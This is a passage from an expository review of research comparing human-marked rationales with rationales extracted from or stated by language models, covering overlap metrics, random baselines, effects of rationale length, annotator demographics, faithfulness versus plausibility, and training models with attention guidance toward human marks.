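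A common way to calculate it is to take the precision at each point where recall rises and multiply it by the size of the rise. In the example, recall rises by 0.25 at "not", "funny", "never" and "land", where precision is 1, 1, 1 and 0.67:

AUPRC = 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.67) = 0.92

The two unmarked words that rank above "land" cost 0.08. What happens below "land" makes no difference, because recall is already complete.

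A random ranking has an expected AUPRC of roughly the share of words that people marked, so the same score can be good on one dataset and poor on another. In ERASER, assigning random scores to words gave an AUPRC of 0.357 on e-SNLI, 0.259 on film reviews and 0.014 on medical trial reports. Mihaila and colleagues also report ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one. A random ranking has an expected ROC-AUC of 0.5, whatever share of words people marked.

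AUPRC suits researchers who want to know whether a method ranks words as people would. It is less informative about the explanation a user would see, which is a particular selection of words whose length someone has to choose. AUPRC also requires a score for every word. A self-explanation that lists only "not" and "funny" does not rank the other eight words, so a study that compares self-explanations with attribution methods usually has to use F1 or kappa and choose k.

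## What the comparisons between human and model rationales have found

The GLUE-X results on sentiment, from 2022 and 2023, show little overlap between human and model rationales. Yang and colleagues trained 19 language models on SST-2, a set of short film-review texts, and extracted the models' rationales for full reviews from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon. Averaged over the three sources, F1 with the human rationales ranged from 0.115 for RoBERTa-large to 0.205 for ELECTRA-small, compared with 0.84 to 0.87 between the two annotators.

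### How much of the gap is length

ELECTRA-small had a precision of 0.152 and a recall of 0.425. Since its recall was about 2.8 times its precision, it selected about 2.8 times as many words as people marked. Suppose people marked a words and the model selected r times as many, including every one of theirs. Then

highest possible F1 = 2a / (a + ra) = 2 / (1 + r)

With r = 2.8, the ceiling is 0.53. RoBERTa-large selected about 3.5 times as many words as people did, so its ceiling is 0.44.

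A human annotator who marked 2.8 times as many words as her colleague would also score at most 0.53, even if she included every word the colleague had marked. Length alone could therefore account for about half of the gap between 0.87 and 0.21.

The rest is disagreement about which words to select. For a single text, dividing F1 by its ceiling gives recall. ELECTRA-small's recall was 0.425, so it missed more than half of the words people marked, even though it selected nearly three times as many words as they did.

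The two figures also measure different things. The 0.87 measures how consistently two trained people apply a rule, while the 0.21 measures how well the words that affect a model's output match the result of that rule. The annotators worked from the same instructions and examples and could mark only four classes of word. The models were trained on much shorter texts, with labels but no rationales.

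It is hard to tell how bad a score of 0.21 is without a random baseline. The expected precision of a random selection of any length equals the share of words people marked, but Yang and colleagues do not report that share. If it was 12%, as was often the case in Sullivan's experiment, ten of the 19 models were less precise than a random selection, whereas all 19 were more precise if it was 5%.

### Do smaller models overlap more with people?

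Yang and colleagues observe that small models' rationales can overlap more with human rationales than large models' do, and ELECTRA-small has the highest F1. They describe this as consistent with ERASER, but the ERASER results compare ways of selecting words, not sizes of the same model. Comparing models within a family is a fairer test because they share a design but differ in size. The table lists F1 from the smallest model to the largest.

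| Family | Sentiment | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.165, 0.181 | 0.315, 0.330 |
| T5 | 0.165, 0.174, 0.177 | 0.309, 0.323, 0.337 |
| GPT-2 | 0.131, 0.139, 0.141 | 0.324, 0.331, 0.334 |
| XLNet | 0.137, 0.162 | 0.332, 0.347 |
| ELECTRA | 0.205, 0.177, 0.202 | 0.320, 0.350, 0.344 |
| BART | 0.168, 0.163 | 0.323, 0.313 |
| RoBERTa | 0.149, 0.115 | 0.338, 0.349 |

On sentiment, F1 rises with model size in the first four families, falls in BART and RoBERTa, and has no clear order in ELECTRA. Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between size and F1 is about −0.24, which could easily be chance. Family seems to matter more than size. The ELECTRA models ranked first, second and sixth, while the GPT-2 models ranked 15th, 16th and 18th.

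Overlap did not rise consistently with accuracy either. RoBERTa-large labelled 93.1% of the sentiment texts from other sources correctly, slightly more than the human annotators (92.4%), yet it had the lowest overlap. ELECTRA-large was the most accurate model, at 94.7%, and had the second-highest overlap.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has a better design for studying model size, because it compares models only within a family. It tests ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, the largest with more than 70 billion parameters, on the film reviews and e-SNLI pairs from ERASER. The explanations are of a different kind, because the model edits the text so that the label changes. The study then compares the words the model edited with the words people marked.

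### Why GLUE-X scores are higher on sentence pairs

The e-SNLI column comes from an appendix to the GLUE-X paper. Every model has a higher F1 on e-SNLI than on sentiment, and the scores are much closer together, ranging from 0.309 to 0.350. RoBERTa-large, which is last on sentiment, is second on e-SNLI. ELECTRA-small drops from first to 16th.

Yang and colleagues suggest that overlap is higher on e-SNLI because its texts are shorter. This is probably right, but it also means that more of the overlap is due to chance. People marked roughly a quarter of the words in e-SNLI, so words picked at random would have a precision of about 0.25 to 0.27. The models' precision was 0.27 to 0.31, which may be little better than chance, so their higher F1 does not show that they were more like people on inference than on sentiment.

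Yang and colleagues must have calculated F1 for separate pairs, or at least separate groups of pairs, and then averaged the results. ELECTRA-base had an average precision of 0.311 and an average recall of 0.529. The harmonic mean of these averages is 0.39, but the published F1 is 0.35. If the researchers had pooled all the words first, the two numbers would match.

### The ERASER baselines

In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier on the film reviews and another on e-SNLI, each combining BERT with an LSTM. They then ranked the words of each text in several ways, including at random. The table gives each ranking's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), measured against the human rationales.

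| Ranking | Film reviews | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.395 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.416 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.513 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.357 |

LIME's 0.513 on e-SNLI is less impressive given that random scores reach 0.357. On a third dataset, of commonsense questions, LIME scored higher, at 0.544, but this was below the random score of 0.594.

The order of the methods reverses between the two columns. LIME was best on e-SNLI but barely beat chance on film reviews, where attention was best. Text length may partly explain this, because LIME estimates a weight for every word from a limited number of altered copies, which is much easier for a pair of short sentences than for a review of several hundred words.

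DeYoung and colleagues also tested models that select words outright. They trained the two-network design by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola once on labels alone and once on both labels and human rationales. Another model used one BERT to select text and a second to classify it. The selector learned from human rationales and chose whole sentences in film reviews but single words in e-SNLI.

| Model | Film reviews, token F1 | Film reviews, IOU F1 | e-SNLI, token F1 | e-SNLI, IOU F1 |
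|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks, labels only | 0.322 | 0.012 | 0.379 | 0.261 |
| Two networks, labels and rationales | 0.285 | 0.124 | 0.692 | 0.693 |
| Two BERTs, labels and rationales | 0.145 | 0.075 | 0.701 | 0.704 |

The model with the best token F1 on film reviews, 0.322, was trained without human rationales and may have selected words indiscriminately. If people marked 19.1% of the text, as in the exhaustive validation data, selecting every word would give a precision of 0.191, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.32. Jain and colleagues observed models of this design selecting either everything or nothing, and the model's IOU F1 of almost zero is consistent with a selection that ignores where passages begin and end. On e-SNLI, selecting every word would give a token F1 of about 0.40, higher than the model's 0.379.

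Training on human rationales raised token F1 on e-SNLI from 0.38 to about 0.70. The published human figure of 0.80 probably overstates how closely two annotators agree with each other, so the trained models may have come close to human agreement. However, the models had learned to reproduce these particular annotators' marks, including their habit of leaving the premise of neutral pairs unmarked.

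### Language models on sentence pairs

When a language model answers in words, researchers can compare the rationale words it names when asked with those an attribution method extracts from it. Fayyaz and colleagues did this in 2024 on 300 test pairs from e-SNLI. They set the length of each rationale to the number of words people had marked in that pair, so the scores in the table are not affected by the length problem in GLUE-X. For the three open models, the second number is the F1 after fine-tuning (further training on 5,000 labelled pairs).

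| Model | Asked for words | Attention | Saliency | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.40, 0.35 | 0.36, 0.42 | 0.46, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.43 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.46, 0.44 | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.35, 0.47 | 0.35, 0.46 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.43, 0.30 | 0.29, 0.29 | 0.41, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.46 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.53 | – | – | – |
| Random words | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

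GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1, but the researchers could not apply attribution methods to it because OpenAI does not give access to its internal values.

Before fine-tuning, the open models labelled only 31% to 38% of the pairs correctly, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. The researchers told them the correct label before asking for the words, so a model could name many of the right words for an answer it would usually not have given on its own.

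Fine-tuning greatly improved accuracy. Overlap with human rationales rose for saliency and Input×Gradient in all three models, but fell for the words the models named when asked. It fell most for Llama-3, from 0.43 to 0.30, which is close to the random score. Over ten rounds of fine-tuning, Llama-3's accuracy and the overlap of its self-explanations had a correlation of −0.90. Successive rounds of one training run are not independent observations, so this correlation shows a trend only in that run. A plausible reason for the drop is that training a model to produce only labels makes it worse at following other instructions.

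Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attribution methods generally match human rationales better than self-explanations do, especially after fine-tuning. They base this on nine comparisons, with three open models each tested on three datasets. The other two datasets are FEVER, the collection of factual claims, and MedicalBios, in which a model infers a medical occupation from a short biography.

Before fine-tuning, saliency beat the self-explanations in four of the nine comparisons, and Input×Gradient beat them in five. Three of each method's wins were on FEVER, where the self-explanations of all three open models had F1 scores between 0.21 and 0.29, below the 0.34 for random words. After fine-tuning, each method beat the self-explanations in seven of the nine comparisons.

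The result on FEVER probably reflects the form of the rationales more than their content. Its annotators marked whole sentences, so the reference includes many words that nobody would list as a reason. A model that answers with a few key words from different places misses most of the reference. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.43 on FEVER when it was given the number of words to select, but only 0.29 when it was not.

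Self-explanations did best on MedicalBios. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.61 and Llama-3 0.60, compared with 0.22 for random words. The biographies contain terms such as "surgical training" that point directly to the occupation. Before fine-tuning, no attribution method beat self-explanations for any open model. The general conclusion in favour of attribution methods therefore holds best for small open models fine-tuned for the task.

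### Language models on sentiment and longer texts

Brandl and Eberle's *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* covers a wider range of texts. The paper first appeared in 2024, but the scores below come from a later version with models released up to 2025: Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. The researchers measured overlap with Cohen's kappa because F1 rises with the share of words selected, even if they are chosen at random.

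Brandl and Eberle used two sets of English sentences from SST-2. In the first, about eight people had marked each of 263 sentences. They kept only the marks of people who had chosen the correct label, and set the threshold for including a word in the human rationale at half of those people. In the second set, two native speakers with linguistic training marked each of 250 sentences after seeing the correct label.

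The news articles come from RaFoLa, a dataset about forced labour, and one person marked most of them. The models predicted whether an article contained evidence of a particular kind of abuse. In the climate dataset, each claim comes with five statements from Wikipedia, and each marked word counts as either supporting or contradicting the claim.

| Texts | Average tokens | Kappa between models and people |
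|---|---|---|
| English film-review sentences | 21 | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| News: abusive working and living conditions | 945 | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| News: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| News: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| Climate claims | 200 | 0.12 to 0.24 |

The researchers attribute the differences to text length and task complexity. Length can't fully explain them, because the climate texts are much shorter than the news articles but have lower kappas than two of the four kinds of abuse. The news articles also vary a great deal. Evidence of overtime and violence tends to contain distinctive words such as "hours" and "sexual". The words marked for the other two kinds are often general ones, such as "workers" and "labour", which occur throughout the dataset.

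Some of the low overlap on the climate claims reflects disagreement among people, since the three annotators had an average kappa of only 0.36 with one another. Gemma3's 0.24 is therefore less poor than it looks, though the two figures are not exactly comparable because Gemma3's comes from comparing it with the annotators' combined marks.

Comparisons between the models are less reliable than they appear in the table. For the film reviews and news articles, the researchers asked a model for its reasons only if it had classified the text correctly. This hardly affects the results for film reviews, because all four models classified about 98% or more of them correctly. On news articles, however, each model's kappa was calculated from a different selection of texts. Gemma3 had some of the highest kappas although it classified poorly overall, with an F1 of 0.25 for abuse of vulnerability. It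 may have recognised only the obvious cases, and the important words may also have been easiest to find in those texts.

Translation affected the rationales more than the labels. The second set of film-review sentences also exists in Danish and Italian. Mistral still classified these versions almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.97, but the kappas between its rationales and the human ones were only 0.32 and 0.31. Gemma3's kappa fell to 0.33 in Danish. Different people marked each language, so part of the drop could come from differences between annotators.

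Brandl and Eberle also compared the kinds of words that humans and models selected. They took the 5% of tokens whose removal affected the models most, had GPT-5 summarise samples, and counted features of the text. They describe the human rationales in the news articles as more narrative, with words such as "victims" and "poverty", and the models' rationales as more factual, with figures and place names.

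The counts only weakly support this contrast. Very common words made up 34% to 39% of the human selections and 35% to 38% of the models' self-explanations. The selections by layer-wise relevance propagation differed much more from both, with only 12% to 25% very common words and more names of people and organisations.

A much smaller comparison from 2026 is consistent with the results for short film reviews. While developing prompts for labelling data, Mihaila and colleagues compared three older language models with human marks on 30 sentences from SST-2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 0.69, Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.68 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.60. If people and models both marked about 30% of the words, these scores correspond to kappas between 0.43 and 0.56, within the range of 0.4 to 0.6. The same models differed far more when the task was to mark the faulty words in ungrammatical sentences, with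 F1 scores of 0.81, 0.63 and 0.37.

### Pairs of words and phrases

All these scores treat a rationale as a collection of separate words, so for sentence pairs they ignore how words in one sentence relate to words in the other. With "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", a model that wrongly linked "women" to "walking" would still get credit for picking two of the right words.

Sun scores both words and connections. The thesis dates from 2026, but this chapter reprints a 2025 paper and covers only two older models, BERT and BART. The human reference consists of the linked phrases that Ray Choudhury and colleagues collected for 3,865 pairs from the SNLI dataset.

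The study scores individual words using attention weights, integrated gradients and Shapley values. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the input changes gradually from a neutral starting point to the actual text. Shapley values average the effect of adding a word to many different combinations of the other words.

Related methods score pairs of words, one from each sentence. To get pairs of phrases, a program treats the words as points in a network, groups those with strong connections, and joins neighbouring words within each group. A phrase pair's score is the average score of its word pairs.

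The table gives BERT's average precision, a measure calculated much like AUPRC. The first row compares single words with the words in the human links, and the other rows compare pairs with human pairs.

| Explanation | Attention | Integrated gradients | Shapley | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.776 | 0.707 | 0.755 | 0.763 |
| Word pairs | 0.370 | 0.351 | 0.290 | 0.234 |
| Phrase pairs | 0.574 | 0.394 | 0.302 | 0.338 |

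Single words have the highest scores but compare least well with a random ranking, which only attention beat, by about one point. The random ranking scores so high because Ray Choudhury's annotators linked the longest phrases they could, which made most words part of some link. On e-SNLI, whose pairs also come from SNLI, a random ranking scored only 0.357, so an average precision of 0.76 would be excellent there, although it is chance level here.

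Phrase pairs based on attention scored far better than chance, at 0.574 against 0.338, and also beat chance for BART, at 0.473 against 0.283. But phrase pairs based on Shapley values did worse than chance for BERT, so grouping words into phrases does not help every method.

Sun concludes that explanations made of phrase pairs match human rationales better than single words do, even when the words in each pair are scored individually. The advantage was as large as 14 points for BART, but it was 0.1 points for BERT with Shapley values. The human rationales also consist of phrases, which may favour explanations built the same way.

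Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, also found single words uninformative. Without using human rationales, they tested whether an explanation of one language model's answer helped a second model predict the first model's answer to another question about the same passage. Naming the most influential sentence raised the share of exact predictions by about 14 percentage points, averaged over three models, while naming the most influential word changed it by about one point or less.

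### Which results carry over between studies

Raw scores from different studies are not comparable, but (score − chance) / (1 − chance) gives how far each study's best result lies between chance and a perfect match. This value is close to kappa when the score is F1 and both rationales have the same length.

| Study | Texts | Best explanation | Score | Chance | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
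| DeYoung and colleagues, 2020 | film reviews | attention | 0.417 | 0.259 | 21% |
| DeYoung and colleagues, 2020 | e-SNLI | LIME | 0.513 | 0.357 | 24% |
| Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024 | e-SNLI | GPT-4 Turbo, asked for words | 0.525 | 0.265 | 35% |
| Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024 | FEVER | GPT-4 Turbo, asked for words | 0.432 | 0.339 | 14% |
| Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024 | MedicalBios | GPT-4 Turbo, asked for words | 0.608 | 0.220 | 50% |
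| Sun, 2025 | SNLI | phrase pairs, attention | 0.574 | 0.338 | 36% |

The table leaves out the models that DeYoung and colleagues trained on human rationales, because that training prepared them for this test. The scores from 2020 and 2025 are for rankings and those from 2024 are for selections, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, no method gets more than about halfway from chance to a perfect match. Kappa is already on this scale, and the kappas for short film reviews are mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

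Human and model rationales consistently overlap more when a few distinctive words are enough to determine the label, as in medical biographies, film-review sentences and articles about overtime or violence. They overlap less when the evidence is spread over a long text or depends on how statements relate to each other.

The effect of length is just as consistent. Fayyaz and colleagues compared self-explanations of unrestricted length with ones the same length as the human rationales, using five models on three datasets before any fine-tuning. Matching the human length raised F1 in all 15 cases, by between one and 17 points. Wagner and Foster saw the same effect with attribution methods on restaurant and laptop reviews.

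Whether overlap is higher on sentiment or on inference depends on the texts. In GLUE-X, F1 was higher on sentence pairs than on sentiment. For language models, agreement seems to be higher on sentiment, with kappas of 0.4 to 0.6, than on e-SNLI, where the best model reached the equivalent of about 0.35. But the sentiment texts in GLUE-X were full reviews, while those for the language models were single sentences.

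The extraction method that agrees best with human rationales depends on the model and the dataset. Attention ranked first on the ERASER film reviews and for phrase pairs on SNLI, but last on e-SNLI for all three open language models before fine-tuning.

All the language models with scores here are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. More capable models may overlap more with people, since GPT-4 Turbo overlapped more than GPT-3.5 Turbo on all three datasets. But overlap can't rise much beyond the level at which people agree among themselves, which was a kappa of 0.36 on the climate claims.

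## What overlap with people shows about a model

Researchers who compare model rationales with human ones often want to know whether a model is "right for the right reasons", meaning that it reaches the correct label from evidence a person would accept. If the model selects the words people mark, the researchers infer that it uses the same evidence. Yang and colleagues make this inference when they treat overlap as a sign of how much to trust a model.

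The GLUE-X results don't fit well with the idea that low overlap with human rationales means a model relies on accidents of its training data. Such a model should do worse on texts from other sources, but RoBERTa-large, which had the lowest overlap of the 19 models on sentiment, had the third-highest average score on unfamiliar data across the eight GLUE-X tasks. ELECTRA-small, which had the highest overlap, tied for 15th in accuracy on unfamiliar sentiment texts. Across the 19 models, the rank correlation between that accuracy and overlap is about 0.12, so overlap would hardly have helped predict how well a model would do on those texts.

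### Overlap as an alarm

A more modest argument for measuring overlap is that it can expose a model that uses irrelevant words. The crude classifier from the first section, which calls every review containing "film" negative, could look accurate if the word also happened to coincide with negative labels in the test set. If an extraction method correctly ranks "film" first, overlap with human rationales will be close to zero, and a researcher will know to examine that word. Measuring overlap won't expose the problem if the method misses the word, or if the model misuses words that people do mark.

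*What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, by Sen, Samory and colleagues (not the Sen who led Yelp-HAT), gives an example of such misuse. In "He's not too bad", an annotator marks "not", "too" and "bad". A model that selects "not" and "bad" and a model that selects "too" and "bad" both have an F1 of 0.80, although the second has missed the negation.

An experiment with planted cues gives some idea of how well low overlap with human rationales works as a warning. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed the punctuation in a quarter, half or three quarters of 500 film reviews from Zaidan's collection. They replaced every full stop and question mark with an exclamation mark in the positive reviews they chose, and every full stop and exclamation mark with a question mark in the negative ones. They trained BERT on the resulting set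 and tested it on unchanged reviews and on reviews with the marks swapped, so that the punctuation matched the wrong label.

The table gives BERT's F1 on the labels, then how well its attention weights and its SHAP values, which estimate Shapley values, overlap with human rationales. The overlap score is ROC-AUC, and a random ranking gets 0.5.

| Training reviews changed | Labels, unchanged reviews | Labels, swapped marks | Overlap, attention | Overlap, SHAP |
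|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 75% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The model in the first row followed the punctuation almost every time it conflicted with the words. Yet its overlap was only slightly below that of a BERT trained on all 1,472 unchanged reviews, which scored 0.64 for attention and 0.61 for SHAP. Overlap fell as the cue became more common, and overlap for attention fell to chance level in the last row, but by then the model's poor label score on unchanged reviews would have shown that something was wrong. The test may be too harsh if the researchers measured overlap on unchanged reviews, where the model had no planted cue to use.

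### Plausible rationales from unfaithful methods

The distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg draw between plausibility and faithfulness explains why overlap can mislead. An overlap score depends both on which words the model uses and on whether the extraction method finds them:

| | The model uses the marked words | The model uses other words |
|---|---|---|
| The method finds what the model uses | high overlap | low overlap |
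| The method finds something else | high or low | high or low |

A program could pick words such as "dull" and "enchanting" from a list without using the classifier it is supposed to explain. Its selections would overlap well with human rationales whatever the classifier was, even if the classifier had learned nothing.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that tests of faithfulness should not use the correct labels that people provide, because we need to explain a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels the example sentence "positive" based only on the word "funny". A faithful explanation would mark only "funny", which has an F1 of 0.40 with the human rationale "not funny" and "never land". An unfaithful explanation that marked all four words would score 1, even though it hid the classifier's mistake.

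Not all researchers are trying to measure faithfulness. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) measure plausibility because they want to know which people's rationales a model resembles. But they add in a footnote that their scores also reflect how far models are right for the right reasons. That does not follow, because whether a model is right for the right reasons depends on which reasons it used.

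A better reply is that Jacovi and Goldberg themselves expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation is an approximation and leaves something out. They therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, which may differ between tasks and even between texts. If other tests show that a method is faithful enough on short film reviews, its overlap with people on those reviews is some evidence about the model. Answering the objection then requires evidence that the extraction method is faithful, which Yang and colleagues do not supply for theirs.

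Herrewijnen and colleagues found that models with better label scores tended to have higher SHAP overlap. BERT trained on 100 film reviews had a label F1 of 0.57 and an overlap of 0.33, while BERT trained on the full set had 0.92 and 0.61. But this comparison includes models that had learned almost nothing. Among the GLUE-X models, which had all learned the task, the relationship nearly disappeared.

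### Whose rationales form the reference

Overlap also depends on who marked the words. Jakobsen and colleagues collected rationales from 744 people in six groups, defined by race or ethnicity (Black or African American, Latino or Hispanic, or white) and age (under 36 or over 37). Each person labeled about ten texts and clicked on the words that supported each label. Every text received one annotation from each group.

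The texts were 263 film-review sentences from SST-2, 500 commonsense questions from CoS-E, and 480 sentences from DynaSent, a collection of customer reviews designed to be difficult for classifiers. For the commonsense questions, annotators followed Chiang and Lee's instruction to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence. The researchers compared rationales only for the 522 texts on which all six groups chose the same label. This prevents disagreement about labels from affecting the scores, but it leaves out 58% of the texts, probably including many where people's backgrounds matter most.

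F1 between pairs of groups was 0.60 to 0.67 on DynaSent, 0.52 to 0.64 on SST-2 and 0.41 to 0.52 on CoS-E. The CoS-E questions leave more room for different reasons. When asked where one would find people standing in a line outside, annotators who agree on "bus depot" might mark either "people standing" or "a line outside".

The researchers also compared each group's rationales with rationales drawn at random from the other five groups. Young Black annotators had the lowest average F1, 0.54, and both white groups had the highest, 0.58. This difference is hard to interpret because we can't tell whether members of a group agree with each other more than with outsiders when there is only one annotation per group.

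#### The match between models and groups

Jakobsen and colleagues then fine-tuned 16 models on each dataset, including versions of ALBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They extracted model rationales with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and with attention rollout, which combines attention weights across a network's layers. For each group, they kept as many top-scoring words as that group marked on average.

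The paper concludes that models generally align best with older and/or white annotators. On the two sentiment datasets, the models matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except for white annotators on SST-2. With LRP, the average F1 was 0.29, and the gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. On CoS-E, alignment did not differ greatly between groups.

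Length may explain much of this pattern. Longer rationales overlap more by chance, and the groups marked different shares of the words:

| Group | DynaSent | SST-2 | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, older | 33.7% | 32.1% | 31.9% |
| Black, younger | 32.5% | 25.1% | 32.9% |
| Latino, older | 31.5% | 30.7% | 34.1% |
| Latino, younger | 29.8% | 27.8% | 32.2% |
| White, older | 34.7% | 29.1% | 33.3% |
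| White, younger | 29.1% | 32.7% | 33.6% |

On the sentiment datasets, older annotators marked more words than younger ones in every comparison except among white annotators on SST-2, and the models' results have the same exception. On CoS-E, where the models showed no large group differences, all six groups marked similar amounts. Chance F1 is roughly the share of words marked, so these differences in the amount marked could by themselves produce gaps of several points.

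Jakobsen and colleagues explain the SST-2 exception differently. The dataset's texts come from the film website Rotten Tomatoes, whose informal language they describe as popular among younger users.

Random selections of these lengths would score an F1 of roughly 0.3, or slightly less because the length of human rationales varies between texts. The average F1 with LRP was 0.29, so the average model matched people about as well as a random selection would. This makes it hard to say whose reasons a model shares.

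#### Larger models

Larger models classified the texts better but often had lower overlap, which surprised the researchers. They report these rank correlations between model size and F1:

| Extraction method | DynaSent | SST-2 | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| LRP | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

All of these except the zero are statistically significant in the paper. But the tests treat each model's six scores, one per group, as independent, although they come from the same model. With only 16 models, a correlation of −0.4 could easily be due to chance.

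The CoS-E column illustrates the faithfulness problem. Both rows use the same models and texts, but larger models look less like people under one method and more like people under the other. Jakobsen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rationales from the two methods are often uncorrelated.

Model size had no clear effect on the gap between groups. Four of the models were distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate a larger model. One of these, DistilRoBERTa, had the highest overlap of any model, at 0.36, but the other three were close to average. Distillation did not consistently narrow the gap between groups either.

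The study has other limits. Many people recruited as Latino described themselves as white in the survey, so the researchers replaced them, and the remaining participants may not represent everyone who identifies as Latino. All the models used the same standard training settings, and none generated text. Jakobsen and colleagues expect models to be less reliable for groups whose rationales the models do not match, but they did not test this. In their data, a model that agreed well with a group's labels did not necessarily match its rationales.

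#### Concepts that people dispute

The choice of annotators probably matters more when people disagree about what a label means. Sen and colleagues argue that overlap can help someone decide whether to accept a spelling correction, but that moderators can learn little from it about concepts such as sexism or hate speech. They recommend keeping the differences between annotators visible, because the texts annotators disagree on may be the ones that show what a disputed concept covers.

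Human rationales can also be poor reasons. Sen and colleagues consider "women" and "terrible drivers" a good rationale for labelling "women are terrible drivers" as sexist, because the sentence generalises about women. An annotator who marks only "terrible" misses this. Even with the good rationale, a classifier that flags every post mentioning women would get credit for selecting "women", although it has learned a biased rule.

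Sen and colleagues add that researchers sometimes use models to discover patterns nobody has noticed. In that case, low overlap doesn't mean the model has failed, because a model that selected only the words people already mark would reveal no new patterns.

### Training models to use the marked words

If human rationales are the right reasons, a model that learns to use them should become more accurate, especially on unfamiliar texts where accidental cues no longer help. Testing this is more direct than measuring overlap because it measures a change in the model's performance.

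In the oldest result, from 2007, Zaidan and colleagues used rationales to raise accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. The test set had only 200 reviews, so the gain was about seven more correct answers. The test reviews came from the same source as the training reviews, and one researcher had marked all the rationales, so the result does not show whether rationales would help on unfamiliar texts or with other annotators. A classifier trained without the unmarked text did worse than one trained on whole reviews, so the unmarked text was useful too.

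Their classifier gave each word a weight and added up the weights, and training with rationales changed those weights directly. For networks such as BERT, researchers usually guide attention instead, by adding a second term to the loss (the quantity that training reduces):

total loss = label loss + λ × mismatch between attention and human marks

The constant λ sets how much the human marks count. A network can reduce the mismatch without using the marked words more to choose the label, because attention weights are only one part of the calculation.

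#### More overlap without more accuracy

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues guided BERT's attention in this way on the HateXplain posts in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025). The table compares their model with an unguided BERT and an earlier guided one, using each model's attention as its explanation.

| | Unguided BERT | Earlier guided BERT | Eilertsen and colleagues |
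|---|---|---|---|
| IOU F1 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.539 |
| Token F1 | 0.497 | 0.411 | 0.651 |
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.698 | 0.696 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.447 | 0.424 | 0.417 |

IOU F1 more than quadrupled, but accuracy hardly changed. Comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence when the selected words are removed, did not improve either. Sufficiency, where lower is better, improved from 0.057 for the unguided BERT to −0.013.

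Eilertsen and colleagues guided one of the 144 attention heads in this version of BERT toward human marks, then used the same head as the explanation. The high overlap therefore shows mainly that this head learned to reproduce those marks. Results were similar for other heads and for several layers, so almost any part of the network seems to learn this easily.

The guided model was also worse than the unguided one at telling toxic posts from normal ones when both mentioned social groups, scoring 0.714 against 0.762 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It did better, at 0.835 against 0.757, on a measure of whether a model misses toxic posts that mention such groups. These results are consistent with the guided model having learned to treat group names as evidence of toxicity, but the scores alone are not enough to establish this.

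#### Six datasets and four models

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, also from November 2025, tested attention guidance more widely. Its datasets covered film-review sentences, e-SNLI, hate speech, argument detection, and two tasks on recognising types of phrases and names. Some had several versions, for 14 tasks in all. The researchers trained BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo on each task, three times with guidance and three times without. The models saw human rationales only during training.

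Guidance raised the average score in 27 of the 56 combinations of task and model, but by the paper's count the gain was consistent across runs in only about ten. No model improved consistently on film reviews or e-SNLI, and ModernBERT and GPT-Neo got slightly worse on e-SNLI.

The best evidence for human rationales came from detecting arguments on unfamiliar topics, such as the minimum wage. BERT's F1 rose by 14%, from 0.69 to about 0.79, which nearly closed the gap to its score of about 0.82 on familiar topics. The other three models did not benefit on unfamiliar topics. The largest gain overall was 22%, for ModernBERT on hate speech, but its starting score was so low that it still scored below an unguided BERT.

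These results leave open whether BERT gained from the words people chose or simply from having its attention guided. Testing this would require guiding a model's attention towards randomly chosen words.

#### Human words against random words

Herrewijnen and colleagues made that comparison by counting the words people had marked in each training text and picking the same number at random, from the unmarked words wherever possible. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, on sentiment, hate speech and people's stance on political topics. They varied the amount of training data from 100 texts to the full set, tried five ways of calculating the mismatch, and ran each final setup three times.

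The table shows BERT's average label F1 after training on Zaidan's film reviews and testing on four other collections of reviews, mostly of products and local businesses. The guided scores are averages over the five ways of calculating the mismatch.

| Training reviews | No guidance | Human words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
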